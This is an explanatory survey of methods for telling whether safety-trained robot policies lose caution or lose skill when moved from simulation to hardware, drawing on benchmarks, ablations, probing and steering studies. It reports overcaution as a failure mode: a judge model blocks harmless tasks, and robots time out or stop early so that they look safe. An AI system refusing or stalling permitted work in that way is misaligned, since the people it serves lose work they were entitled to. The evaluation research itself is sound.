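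A second version of Chen and colleagues' safeguard shows how easily this can happen. It replaced the rules with a judge, a separate vision-language model that assessed the scene and the instruction and froze the arm if it classified the next step as harmful. The judge blocked harmless tasks most often in the fire category, where flames were visible, and a baby in the scene also led it to block them. Yet it allowed every attempt to throw a gold ring or an identity card into a bin. The judge made these errors, not the policy that controlled the arm, but a policy trained to refuse could make similar ones.

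A stricter test would use pairs of tasks that are easy to confuse. For example, researchers could ask the robot to move a cup past a lit candle at a safe distance, and to put a towel over a candle whose flame is hard to see. A policy that reacts only to flames would get both wrong.

A policy may also ignore the cue. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes VLA policies that act on what they see even when it conflicts with the instruction. In one physical trial, the robot grasped a Coke instead of the intended object. If twins differ only in their instructions, such a policy will do the same thing in both and seem reckless, when it has actually ignored the instructions.

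Refusing an instruction is also only one form of caution. The delivery robot's instruction is harmless, so its caution lies in how fast it drives, how much room it leaves and when it waits. A robot could refuse every time to put a fork in an outlet and still brush past a child at full speed.

### A glass vase and its replica

For physical hazards, engineers could put a glass vase beside the delivery robot's route on half of its runs and an unbreakable replica in the same place on the other half. Both require the same steering, so the robot's steering error is the same, and a consistent difference in speed or clearance would have to come from a response to the object.

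Clearance is also a far more sensitive measure than a count of contacts. Suppose the robot's path varies around its intended line with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and the robot aims to pass the replica at 6 centimetres and the glass at 8. With 50 passes of each, the difference between the two average clearances has a standard error of 0.6 centimetres, so a 2-centimetre gap would be easy to detect. The expected number of contacts is about 1 for the replica and 0.2 for the glass, which is too few to show a difference.

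If the robot leaves the same clearance around glass as around plastic, it may not distinguish the two, or it may distinguish them and treat them alike. It may also leave so much room around everything that the glass needs no more. The size of the clearance would reveal this last case, and a separate test of the robot's perception could help tell the first two apart.

The replica must still look different enough from the glass for a camera to tell them apart. Otherwise, even a perfectly cautious robot would treat the two alike. But if they look different, the robot may be responding to the look and not to the danger. Engineers can't fully solve this problem, because a robot that hasn't touched an object can only judge it by its appearance. They can reduce it by using several pairs that differ in different ways, such as a full and an empty cup, or a sleeping dog and a stuffed toy. A robot with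 a habit tied to one visual cue is unlikely to leave more room for the dangerous object in every pair.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. *The influence of object identity on obstacle avoidance reaching behaviour* (2014) describes an experiment in which people reached for a target as quickly as they could, past a glass that was either full of water or empty. The glasses had the same shape and stood in the same positions. When a collision was likely, people's hands veered further from the full glass than from the empty one.

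Kangur, Billino and Hesse (2017), in *Keeping Safe*, expected the same for fragile glasses. Their 28 participants each made 80 reaches past either a martini glass or a sturdier lager glass. Their hands took similar paths past both, although movements past the martini glass lasted about 15 milliseconds longer. The researchers point out that they matched the two glasses only at their widest part. A martini glass narrows to a stem, so a hand on the same path was further from most of the glass. This difference in shape may have hidden the effect they were looking for.

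Results are also easier to interpret when the dangerous object is an obstacle beside the path than when it is being carried. In *A Study of Human-Robot Handover through Human-Human Object Transfer* (2023), people took longer to hand over a full cup than an empty one. But a full cup has to stay upright, which makes the movement harder, so the extra time may reflect difficulty as well as care. In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (2021), people moved some glasses full of water and others holding the same weight in coins. Matching the weight is a partial remedy, because only the water can spill. The contents of an obstacle don't change what the hand has to do.

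The same objection applies to robots that carry things. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a robot arm could turn a dry sponge freely above electronic devices but had much tighter limits on its movement when it held a cup of water. The contrast isn't evidence of caution in a learned policy, because a safety filter imposed the limits and the sponge and cup differ in shape.

### Robots that pass children, vases and boxes

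*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest robot version of the replica test. A simulated robot crosses a kitchen past one obstacle, which may be living (such as a baby or a dog), fragile (such as a vase) or robust (such as a cardboard box). The benchmark combines five kitchen layouts with seven routes to make 35 settings, and only the obstacle changes within each setting.

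The researchers measure the robot's smallest clearance and its speed divided by its distance from the obstacle. A robot that passes half a metre away at 1 metre per second scores 2, and halving its speed or doubling its distance would lower the score to 1. They use similar ratios for acceleration and jerk to measure how smoothly it moves. For each measure, they use Kendall's τ to check whether the robot was most careful near living obstacles and least careful near robust ones. If it left 40 centimetres for a box, 55 for a vase and 50 for a child, two of the three pairs would be in the expected order, so τ would be (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The average over settings and measures is the Semantic Sensitivity Index. It is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a robot that treats all obstacles alike.

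| How the model controls the robot | Successes without a collision | Index |
|---|---|---|
| VLA policy, which outputs movements directly | 40.6–57.8% | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| Selects the next point on a camera image | 77.8–89.5% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Writes a program that sets clearance and speed | 94.9–99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The middle row is the most useful for separating caution from skill. These robots usually reached their goal without touching anything, so a collision count would have made them look fairly careful, but they moved past a baby much as they moved past a box.

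The VLA scores call for more caution because they rest on only 6 of the 35 settings. The comparison uses only runs that every policy completed without a collision. Living obstacles also tend to be larger, which narrows the passage and could by itself push the index below zero. Comparing each living obstacle with an exact replica would remove that problem. The index also depends only on order and ignores the size of the difference, so a robot that leaves one extra centimetre for a child scores as well as one that leaves fifty.

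Bae and colleagues then traced where the distinction between obstacles was lost, using Qwen3.5-9B, a model that steers the robot by writing a program. When they asked the model only for a suitable clearance and speed, its answers ordered the obstacles almost perfectly, with an index of 0.98. When it had to write the whole program at once, the index for the same two values fell to 0.45, and the index for the robot's actual movement was 0.38.

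Asking for the values separately brought their index back to 0.97 but raised the movement's score only to 0.39. The program was written to slow the robot within a certain distance of the obstacle, but the clearance it set kept the robot outside that distance, so the lower speed never applied. The researchers then had the model choose the clearance first and fit the slow zone to it, and the movement's score rose to 0.58. Of the four steps from danger to movement, the model had registered the hazard and judged it sensibly, and the fault came at a later step. Someone watching the first program's movements could easily have attributed the fault to indifference.

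Changing only the kitchen's colours and textures also affected the improved program. In the new style, the robot failed 24 tasks that it had previously completed without a collision, while nine tasks changed the other way. All 24 involved a child or a pet, and in 15 of them the robot ran out of time without touching anything. The average slow zone in these tasks had grown from 106 to 130 centimetres. At least some of the failures may therefore have come from more caution than the task allowed, although they would look like lost skill if judged by success rate alone.

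Instructions to be careful did little to help the VLA policies. When the researchers told one of them to avoid the named obstacle, slow down and keep its distance, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision fell from 38.7 to 34.7 per cent. All of these tests were run in simulation. For physical robots, Bae and colleagues suggest mixed reality, in which a robot drives through a real room while software adds the baby or the vase to its camera images, so that a failed test hurts nobody.

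## Ablation experiments that separate caution, perception and skill

In an ablation, experimenters remove, replace or restore one part of the robot or its training and observe what depends on it. The scene stays the same, whereas twin scenarios keep the robot the same and change the danger in the scene. To study caution, experimenters can start by removing the training that should have produced it.

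Engineers can do this by training two policies with the same simulator, network, learning algorithm and reward. Only one of them, the cost-trained policy, also has to keep its safety cost within a budget. The other is the reward-only policy. They then run both in simulation and on hardware, ideally with several copies of each, because chance can make even identically trained policies differ. (The reward-only policy may well drive into people, so its hardware runs need padded dummies.)

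Here are possible results for the delivery robot, in violations per 100 runs.

| | Simulation | Hardware | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only policy | 25 | 40 | 15 more, or 1.6 times as many |
| Cost-trained policy | 5 | 20 | 15 more, or 4 times as many |
| Benefit of cost training | 20 fewer, or a fivefold reduction | 20 fewer, or a twofold reduction | Intact as a difference, smaller as a ratio |

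An engineer who subtracts would conclude that cost training protects people as well in the building as in the simulator, but one who divides would conclude, with equally correct arithmetic, that it has lost much of its effect.

### Choosing between the difference and the ratio

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they test two treatments together. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for whether one factor changes the effect of another. Applied to the robot, with C for cost-trained, R for reward-only, S for simulation and H for hardware, they are

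p_CH − p_CS − p_RH + p_RS = 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.40 + 0.25 = 0

(p_CH × p_RS) / (p_CS × p_RH) = (0.20 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.40) = 2.5

No change corresponds to a result of 0 on the difference scale and 1 on the ratio scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales. Cost training and the move to hardware both affect violations, so the engineers were bound to find a change on at least one scale. Their reason for preferring one scale has to come from how the violations happen.

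The difference between the two policies' violation counts is the right measure if hardware adds violations that neither policy could have avoided, in runs that both would otherwise have completed safely. Suppose that in 15 of the 100 runs the person stands behind a glass door that the robot's sensors don't register. Both policies then have 15 more violations, and cost training prevents as many violations as before in the other 85 runs. This condition fails if the fault strikes at random, because it would sometimes affect a run that was going to end in a violation anyway. A fault that raises the cost-trained policy's count from 5 to 20 would then raise the reward-only policy's count from 25 to about 37 instead of 40.

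The ratio is the right scale if a violation happens in stages. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, uses this argument for a model in which early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later factors act only on that group. For the robot, the stages could be approaching a person closely at speed and then failing to stop. Suppose that in simulation the reward-only policy makes 50 close approaches, the cost-trained policy makes 10, and half of them end in a violation, giving 25 and 5 violations. If stopping is harder on hardware, so that 80 per cent of close approaches end in a violation, the counts should rise to 40 and 8. The cost-trained policy actually has 20 violations. On this model, that would take 25 close approaches, two and a half times as many as in simulation, and poor braking doesn't explain that increase.

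Engineers can check which model fits by counting close approaches. If the hardware log contains only 10 for the cost-trained policy, those approaches can't have produced 20 violations, so the ratio model is wrong.

The choice of scale also depends on the purpose of the comparison. According to *Annual Research Review*, researchers generally agree on using differences for public health, where the absolute number of cases matters. For the same reason, a building manager who wants to know how many people cost training protects should use the difference. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) assesses the arguments for each scale in more detail.

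Some results don't depend on the choice of scale. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* describes an interaction as "removable" if it can appear or disappear with a change of scale. A reversal is not removable. If the cost-trained policy had 45 violations on hardware and the reward-only policy had 40, cost training would be harmful on either scale. If the counts were 30 and 40 instead, the benefit would shrink on both scales, from 20 fewer violations to 10 fewer and from a fivefold reduction to a reduction of one quarter.

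The engineers also need many runs. With 100 runs in each of the four cells, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the difference extends about 16 points either side of zero. The interval for the ratio of 2.5 runs from about 0.9 to 7, which includes 1, or no change. Four hundred runs per cell would narrow that interval to between 1.5 and 4.2.

Measuring distances instead of counting violations takes fewer runs, but it again raises the question of whether to compare absolute or proportional changes. Suppose the reward-only policy's average clearance drops from 40 centimetres to 30, and the cost-trained policy's from 80 to 60. The cost-trained policy has lost twice as many centimetres, but both have lost a quarter of their clearance.

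Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, which here means that if caution had survived the transfer, the cost-trained policy's results would have changed by as much as the reward-only policy's did. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that the assumption holds on every scale only in special cases, such as when the two groups would have had identical results in each period. For each range of outcomes, their test adds the change in the comparison group's share to the other group's starting share. If any total is negative, parallel trends can't hold on every scale.

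For example, suppose the reward-only policy passes people at 30 to 40 centimetres in 30 per cent of simulated runs and 15 per cent of hardware runs, while the cost-trained policy does so in 5 per cent of simulated runs. Applying the same 15-point fall to the cost-trained policy predicts a hardware share of minus 10 per cent, which is impossible. The engineers would have to justify their choice between centimetres and percentages. Roth and Sant'Anna found such negative shares in American wage data from 2007 to 2015, for wages of about $5 to $7 an hour.

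### What the comparison of policies leaves out

The benefit of cost training can shrink on both scales even if the robot hasn't lost its caution. If the floor is so slippery that no robot could stop, a policy that brakes for everyone will hit about as many people as one that brakes for nobody. The two policies may also behave alike if the camera detects no one. In both cases, cost training stops helping because the robot lacks the traction or perception it needs to act cautiously.

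The reward-only policy is also an imperfect measure of how much skill the transfer destroys. It probably drives faster, and stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a slippery floor would hurt it more than it would hurt a slower policy. This extra harm to the reward-only policy could hide a loss of caution in the policy being compared with it.

Published hardware trials may not cover all four cells. For instance, As and colleagues compared only policies trained with a cost limit, so we can't tell from their results how a reward-only policy would have performed on the same track.

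### Matching the loss of skill in simulation

Another control estimates how many violations a general loss of skill would produce by itself. Engineers run the cost-trained policy in the simulator again and make the task harder, for example by delaying the motors, adding noise to the robot's position estimate or lowering the floor's friction. They increase the difficulty until the simulated robot completes as few deliveries as the real one, then compare violations. If the real robot still commits more, a general loss of skill doesn't explain the excess.

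The engineers might get the following results with the version of the delivery robot whose deliveries fell from 93 to 50 on hardware while its violations rose from 5 to 20.

| Fault added in simulation until deliveries fall to 50 | Violations in simulation | Excess on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed motors | 17 | 3 |
| Noisy position estimate | 9 | 11 |
| Slippery floor | 24 | −4 |

The size and even the sign of the excess depend on which fault the engineers add. A robot with a poor estimate of its position may get lost in an empty corridor and fail to make a delivery without endangering anyone. A robot on a slippery floor fails mostly when it has to stop. If the engineers match on deliveries alone, they can therefore choose, perhaps without noticing, the fault that supports the explanation they already favour.

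A better approach is to measure the physical robot's faults and copy them in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware and comparing the responses. This test doesn't use the policy, so the policy's caution can't affect the result. If the real wheels respond 40 milliseconds late and the robot slides 15 centimetres further, the engineers can put those figures into the simulator and check whether deliveries fall to 50 without further adjustment. They can also match several measures of skill, such as deliveries, stopping distance and steering error.

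*Physical AI* also warns that success in a simulator may not count as success in reality. A simulator may record a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it wouldn't hold in a real fixture. If a similar mismatch makes deliveries easier to complete in the simulator, engineers who match the delivery rate will add too much difficulty and may overestimate how many violations lost skill can explain.

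Hardware success can also drop because an overcautious robot runs out of time. An engineer who reproduced its low delivery rate in simulation with slippery floors would wrongly model excess caution as lack of skill. The added faults may also push the robot into situations it never met in training, where it doesn't respond cautiously. The control would then attribute some lost caution to lost skill.

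*Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) describes a partial precedent. Researchers corrupted the perception of simulated legged robots in stages and compared the success of several policies. The policy trained with half its view corrupted still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when its perception failed completely, while the others deteriorated much faster. Like the matched control, the experiment varied one ability and left each policy unchanged, but it measured success instead of safety. That difference matters because the successful policy often coped by bumping into an unseen obstacle, backing away and stepping round it. A delivery robot that bumped into people in this way could maintain its delivery rate while accumulating violations.

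If deliveries don't fall on hardware at all, as in case B of the delivery example, the control has nothing to match.

### Restoring one component at a time

Engineers can also improve the physical robot one part at a time. They might give it people's true positions from a motion-capture system, fit a low-level controller that follows the policy's commands more accurately, or add a separate safety module that overrides dangerous actions.

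| What the engineers restore | If violations fall from 20 to about 5 | If violations stay at about 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True positions of people | Hazard perception was probably at fault | The fault is probably in control, judgement or caution |
| Accurate low-level control | Lost skill is likely, though better control may also be covering for weak caution | The fault is probably in perception, judgement or caution |
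| A safety module that uses the robot's own camera and brakes | The camera and brakes were good enough, so the policy was probably misusing them | The module probably suffers from the same bad perception or control |

The bottom row gives the most direct evidence about caution, but the result depends on how the module is set. A module that keeps the robot two metres from everyone could prevent violations on a slippery floor because the wide margin makes up for weak braking. The engineers should therefore set the module to brake no earlier than the policy did in simulation. If it then prevents the violations, the robot could have stopped in time but did not.

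An experimenter can easily supply true positions only if the robot has an input for them. The robot in *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) has such an input because its perception module reduces each camera image to an outline of the objects and a map of distances, and passes only these to the policy. An experimenter could replace them with outlines and distances computed from motion capture and leave the policy unchanged. An experimenter could also replace the separate controller that this robot uses to reduce errors in following arm commands. A network that turns images directly into motor commands has no separate parts to replace, so the experimenter would have to alter the camera image itself.

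The 2023 paper *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* describes an experiment in the simulated Safety Gym tasks that restored perception in only part of a robot's software. The part that planned a route received the true positions of obstacles, while the learned part that followed the route kept its noisy sensor. Performance improved in every environment. Reward improved most on one of the pushing tasks with the simplest robot, and the researchers attribute this to perception having caused most of that robot's errors. Robots that are harder to control have more sources of error that better perception doesn't fix. A small improvement after restoring perception may therefore mean either that perception was already good or that it was one of several problems.

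A replacement can also introduce new faults. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) compares several perception modules for a robot arm. One removed the arm and its tool from the depth image so that the arm wouldn't try to avoid itself. It had a high success rate, but it occasionally removed nearby obstacles too, and the arm hit them. Because the obstacles disappeared from the image when they were closest to the arm, its collisions would have looked reckless to an onlooker.

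### When faults combine

The effects of single repairs often don't add up to the effect of making the repairs together. Suppose the delivery robot's 15 extra violations include 5 in which only the camera failed, 4 in which only the wheels slipped, and 6 in which both happened and either would have been enough to cause a collision. Restoring perception alone removes 5 violations, restoring grip alone removes 4, and restoring both removes all 15. An engineer who tested only the single repairs and added their effects would find 6 violations left over and might blame lost caution.

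Two faults can also combine so that either one appears to account for every collision. Suppose a robot has 15 centimetres to spare when it stops for someone, but it detects people 10 centimetres late and slides 10 centimetres too far. Either error alone would leave 5 centimetres, but together they cause a collision. Fixing either the camera or the grip would prevent all such collisions. Making the robot brake 10 centimetres earlier would also prevent them, which could wrongly suggest that it had lost caution, although it is no less cautious than it was in simulation.

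Engineers can address this by testing the repairs in combination. Three components that can each be restored or left alone give eight versions of the robot, and testing each version 100 times takes 800 runs. That is a lot of runs on a physical robot, but engineers can start with the version in which all three components are restored. If it still has 20 violations, none of the components explains them.

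### A blocker that worked in a gridworld

An early experiment in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) shows what a separate safety module can achieve and where it may fail. The researchers trained software agents in a limited number of simple simulated worlds and tested them in new ones. Each world was a five-by-five grid with one square of lava and one goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and stepping on the lava lost 1. The researchers counted stepping on the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

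The basic agent used a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate the value of each action, then took the action with the highest estimate. Even after training in 1,000 worlds, it sometimes walked into the lava in new ones. Kenton and colleagues then trained a separate network, the blocker, on the agent's recorded actions, each labelled by whether it had led to a catastrophe. In the test worlds, the blocker checked the agent's highest-valued action and rejected it if a catastrophe seemed too likely. It then checked the next best action. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

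The blocker reduced catastrophes without any change to the agent. The agent's training experience therefore contained enough information to avoid some dangers that the agent walked into, which is the pattern in the bottom row of the table. However, the blocker may have achieved some of this reduction by stopping the agent too often. With more than 100 training worlds, the agent solved fewer new worlds with the blocker than without it, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms. Episodes that the blocker ended early also counted as free of catastrophe.

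They then tested agents in a simplified version of the game CoinRun in which lava was the only hazard. They tried methods related to the blocker, but not the blocker itself. One was combining the decisions of five separately trained agents, which had helped in the gridworld. None of these methods significantly reduced catastrophes. They suggest that timing explains the difference. In the gridworld, the fatal step leads straight into the lava, but in CoinRun the player jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, when it is too late to avoid it. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the game, the learning algorithm and the images also changed.

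The delivery robot is more like the CoinRun player. At 2 metres per second it covers 10 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but it needs at least 25 centimetres to stop. A blocker that checked only a twentieth of a second ahead would detect every collision too late. If engineers added it and violations stayed at 20, that wouldn't show that the camera or the brakes were at fault.

The CoinRun agents did carry some warning of their failures. Each of the five estimated how well the game was going, and Kenton and colleagues combined the average estimate μ with the disagreement between the agents σ into a single score:

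U = αμ + βσ

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. Including disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step for agents trained on only ten levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. The researchers propose using such a score to call for human help. Their agents never used the score to choose actions, so the system contained information about danger that had no effect on what the agents did.

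### A robot with an adjustable weight on harm

The cleanest ablation of caution would change how much the robot weighs harm and nothing else. Some planning systems allow this. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, describe CARL, which learns from varied training environments to predict both where an action will lead and whether the result will be catastrophic. When it enters a new environment, it scores each possible sequence of actions A by

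R_λ(A) = R(A) − λg(A)

R(A) is the predicted reward, g(A) is the sum of the predicted probabilities of catastrophe along the way, and λ is a penalty that the designer sets. λ works like the collision weight in the delivery robot's decision to yield. If such a robot had more violations on hardware with λ unchanged, the engineers would know that the weight wasn't the cause and could look for the fault in the robot's predictions or in how it executed the movement.

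Another version of CARL, which needs no labels for catastrophe, ignores an action's best predicted outcomes and scores it by the rest. Suppose one action has nine predicted outcomes worth 10 points and one worth −50, and another always yields 3. An ordinary planner averages all the outcomes, gets 4 and 3, and picks the first action. If CARL averages only the worst half, it gets −2 and 3 and picks the second. Both planners use the same predictions and differ only in how they treat risk.

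CARL normally keeps improving its predictions in the new environment, so experimenters would have to switch this off to hold its skill fixed. The larger limitation is that most learned policies have no λ to adjust, so researchers have to look for something else that has the same effect.

### Looking for danger signals inside a policy

Many cost-trained policies come with a learned cost predictor, a second network that estimates future safety cost during training. Engineers can keep it running on the physical robot and examine its estimates in the seconds before each collision. If the estimate stays low until contact, the danger probably went undetected. If it climbs two seconds before contact and the robot drives on, the camera image must have contained enough information to predict the danger. But the policy usually doesn't use this predictor to choose actions, so a correct estimate doesn't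 show whether the policy's own network recognised the danger.

To examine the policy itself, researchers use a probe. They record the activity in one layer of the network for many scenes, label each scene, for example as "person" or "no person", and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activity, keeping the policy's weights fixed. If the classifier succeeds on scenes it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the label.

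In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed OmniVLA, a VLA model that steers robots towards a goal and learned by copying recorded demonstrations. They took images from SCAND, a set of recordings of robots on outdoor pavements, and used image-editing software to replace each pedestrian with a static object in the same position, such as a bin, traffic cone or fire hydrant.

OmniVLA did not systematically treat people differently from objects in its speed, clearance or choice of path. It reacted instead to visual contrast, planning a wider detour when the researchers made the same pedestrian stand out more from the background. A person in a grey coat against a grey wall would presumably get less room than a bright yellow bollard.

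The probes nevertheless found information about both people and danger.

| What the probe had to recover | Best accuracy | What happened in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the obstacle was a person or an object | 73.8% at layer 9 | Fell to 52.6% at the output layer, close to guessing |
| Whether a collision was approaching, judged from what happened next | 74.2% at layer 24 | Persisted to the final layer |

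Wang and colleagues infer two separate faults. Information about people is lost before it reaches the part of the network that produces movements. Information about approaching danger reaches that part but doesn't lead to preventive action, so the model appears to detect the hazard and fail at a later step.

The accuracies support this only moderately. The 74 per cent accuracy for danger means little without the share of dangerous scenes, because if three quarters of the scenes were safe, a probe that always answered "safe" would do as well. The person probe may have detected traces of image editing, since the scenes with objects had been edited and the original scenes with people had not. The researchers also made edited images in which one pedestrian replaced another, and testing the probe on those against the edited objects would remove this problem.

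### Training a model to use what it registers

Wang and colleagues then trained OmniVLA further using a method called SALSA. Its first stage gives the part of the network that produces movement direct access to a middle layer, where information about people is strongest. This stage also penalises the model unless the robot leaves people at least 15 centimetres more room than matching objects. The second stage uses what happened next in each recording to teach the model to slow down and turn away if the robot was about to come within 30 centimetres of an obstacle, and to stop if it was about to come within 15 centimetres.

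The tests used 4,902 images from recordings kept out of training. A planned path counted as a near-collision if it came within 60 centimetres of any obstacle. The "person test" score is the percentage of matched pairs on which the model correctly distinguished people from objects.

| Version | Near-collisions | Person test |
|---|---|---|
| Original OmniVLA | 2,460 | 52.8% |
| First stage only | 2,580 | 96.0% |
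| Second stage only | 1,043 | 36.0% |
| Both stages | 334 | 93.0% |
| Both, without access to the middle layer | 326 | 41% |
| Both, without labels for future danger | 1,336 | 94% |

The stages interact strongly. If their separate effects added, we would expect about 1,160 near-collisions, and if they multiplied, about 1,090, but there were 334 when the stages were used together. An engineer who had tested only the first stage would have concluded that it was useless for safety.

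The table also shows that responding to people is largely separate from avoiding collisions. After the first stage, the model distinguished people from objects almost every time but did not keep farther from obstacles. Without access to the middle layer, it avoided collisions as well as the full version did but no longer gave people special treatment. The 93 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the full version left people only 4.5 centimetres more room than objects on average.

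Wang and colleagues conclude that SALSA taught the model to act on information it already had. That is plausible, but the training could also have taught it to perceive danger better. Much of the improvement must have come from something other than labels for future danger, because more than half of the reduction in near-collisions occurred without them.

They also put both models on a four-legged Unitree robot. With a pedestrian in the way, the original model collided in one of five trials and reached the goal in one, while the SALSA version reached it in all five without a collision. In a narrow corridor, the original collided in 4 of 13 trials and SALSA in none of 18. There were few trials, and the original model also failed at the task itself, so greater skill may explain part of the difference. The main test used recorded images, so the model's choices did not affect a robot. OmniVLA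 also learned from real recordings instead of a simulator. The study shows that a robot policy can contain a danger signal that does not affect its actions, but not that sim-to-real transfer causes this.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

A probe can recover information that the policy never uses. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that probing a language model can reveal information without establishing its role, an issue researchers have debated for years. The probe itself learns to turn the network's representations into a prediction. For example, a policy that steers down corridors needs to represent how much free space lies ahead. That space shrinks when a person steps out, so a classifier trained on collision labels could use it to predict collisions, even if nothing in the policy treats a collision as something to avoid.

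Danger also depends on what the robot does next. A person two metres ahead is at risk if the robot drives on and at no risk if it turns off. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that ordinary probes miss this because they ask only about the present scene. It proposes to ask whether the network's internal state, together with a candidate movement u, is enough to predict

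ψ(F_u(x))

Here x is the current state of the world, F_u(x) is the state after the movement, and ψ is the quantity of interest, such as the distance to the nearest person. Such a probe comes closer to measuring caution, which is a response to the harm an action would cause, but it still measures only what the network contains.

To find out whether the policy uses a signal, researchers have to change it and watch the behaviour. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) does this for models that judge from a picture or description whether something is safe. It first separates perception from judgement with a plain question, such as whether the item on a saucer is a laundry detergent pod. A model that answers correctly and still calls the situation safe has registered the object and failed to act on it. The researchers then intervene on the network in several ways:

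- Steering adds a pattern of activity associated with one verdict, to find out whether the verdict follows.
- Ablation removes that pattern and leaves the rest of the activity alone.
- Patching replaces one piece of the network's activity in an unsafe case with the matching piece from a safe case, and measures how much of the "safe" verdict returns.

Engineers could adapt all of these to the delivery robot. They would estimate the danger pattern Δ in simulation, as the average activity with a person ahead minus the average without one, then add Δ on hardware while the robot drives down an empty corridor. If the robot slows down, the connection from danger signal to braking still works in the building, and the failures to yield probably begin earlier, in perception. If adding Δ slows the robot in simulation but not on hardware, the signal no longer has its usual effect. If the signal is what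 makes the robot yield, removing Δ when a person is present should make it stop yielding.

Engineers could locate the fault more precisely by patching between simulation and hardware, but only if they copy a small part of the network's activity. Copying an entire layer from a simulated run would always reproduce the simulated action, because the remaining layers have the same weights and would receive the same input.

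*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that steering can influence VLA models by pushing their internal activity towards the pattern typical of successful runs. In steered runs that succeeded, the activity stayed close to that pattern throughout, while in those that failed it shifted only partly or drifted back. This is encouraging, although a robot whose task is going well also receives camera images typical of success, which would make its activity look successful even without steering. The pattern concerned task success, so the result doesn't show whether a danger pattern can be steered in the same way.

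Steering can also fail where probing succeeds. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could easily recover information linked to a software agent's next action. Yet in one test, adding the corresponding pattern produced the intended action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing a longer stretch of activity with that from another case produced the intended action in 20.8 per cent. The researchers warn against concluding that the information has no effect, because they tried only certain layers and patterns and had no pattern they already knew would work.

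An experiment on the delivery robot would need both of these controls. Engineers should first find a pattern that reliably makes the robot do something simple, such as turn left, so that if the danger pattern fails to slow the robot, they can rule out a faulty method. They should also add random patterns of the same size as the danger pattern, because any large enough disturbance to the network may make the robot stop, and engineers could easily mistake that for caution.

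## What published hardware results show about the two causes

The delivery robot's engineers could run all of these tests because they have the robot. Readers of a published study have only what its researchers recorded. Five questions help to judge whether a study can tell lost caution from lost skill:

1. Did the researchers report both task reward (or success) and safety cost on the physical robot?
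2. Did they measure both in the same way in simulation? Otherwise nobody can tell whether violations rose.
3. Did they run a reward-only policy in both settings, to show how much safety came from the cost training?
4. Did they record exposure, so that a robot that stops early doesn't pass for a careful one?
5. Did they change perception or control separately?

None of the studies below does all five, but several rule out particular explanations.

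### SafeVLA in simulation

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with SPOC, a VLA model that had learned household tasks by copying simulated demonstrations. They trained it further by reinforcement learning in simulated homes, penalising violations such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that had passed out of view, knocking over fragile things near the target and touching dangerous equipment. Each violation counted equally. The training algorithm adjusted the penalty to keep the number of violations within a limit, which the researchers set at 20 per cent of the number recorded for FLaRe, a method that trains a VLA model for reward only.

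| Simulated task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.4 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.1 | 92.8% | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 43.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

SafeVLA completed slightly more tasks than FLaRe, so it didn't lower its cost by failing more often. A general gain in skill is also unlikely to explain the drop, because success rose by at most 4.3 percentage points while cost fell by at least 81 per cent.

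*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested the same training method on the search task and counted a run as successful only if it had no violations. The success rate was 59 per cent, with almost the same average cost. If the two tests are comparable, about a third of SafeVLA's successes on that task were unsafe.

### Does SafeVLA stay safe when it fails?

FLaRe's failed runs tended to be its unsafe ones, with a correlation of −0.39 between success and cost. For SafeVLA the correlation was −0.18, with a p-value of 0.014. Zhang and colleagues concluded that SafeVLA's safety was largely decoupled from its success, which is too strong a conclusion from these results. They used a significance threshold of 1 per cent, but the correlation would be significant at the more usual 5 per cent. A correlation can also shrink simply because costs vary less, as they did once training had removed the most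 dangerous runs.

Their second test is more convincing. It used new goals and unfamiliar instructions to make every policy fail almost every time, so differences in task success can't explain the gap in average cost, which was 71.7 for FLaRe, 14.6 for the original SPOC and 2.2 for SafeVLA. The gap might instead come from differences in exposure, because SafeVLA often stopped moving when it found no way to do the task, while the other policies kept colliding with things. Stopping for that reason isn't caution, and measuring cost per metre travelled would help to show how much of the gap exposure explains.

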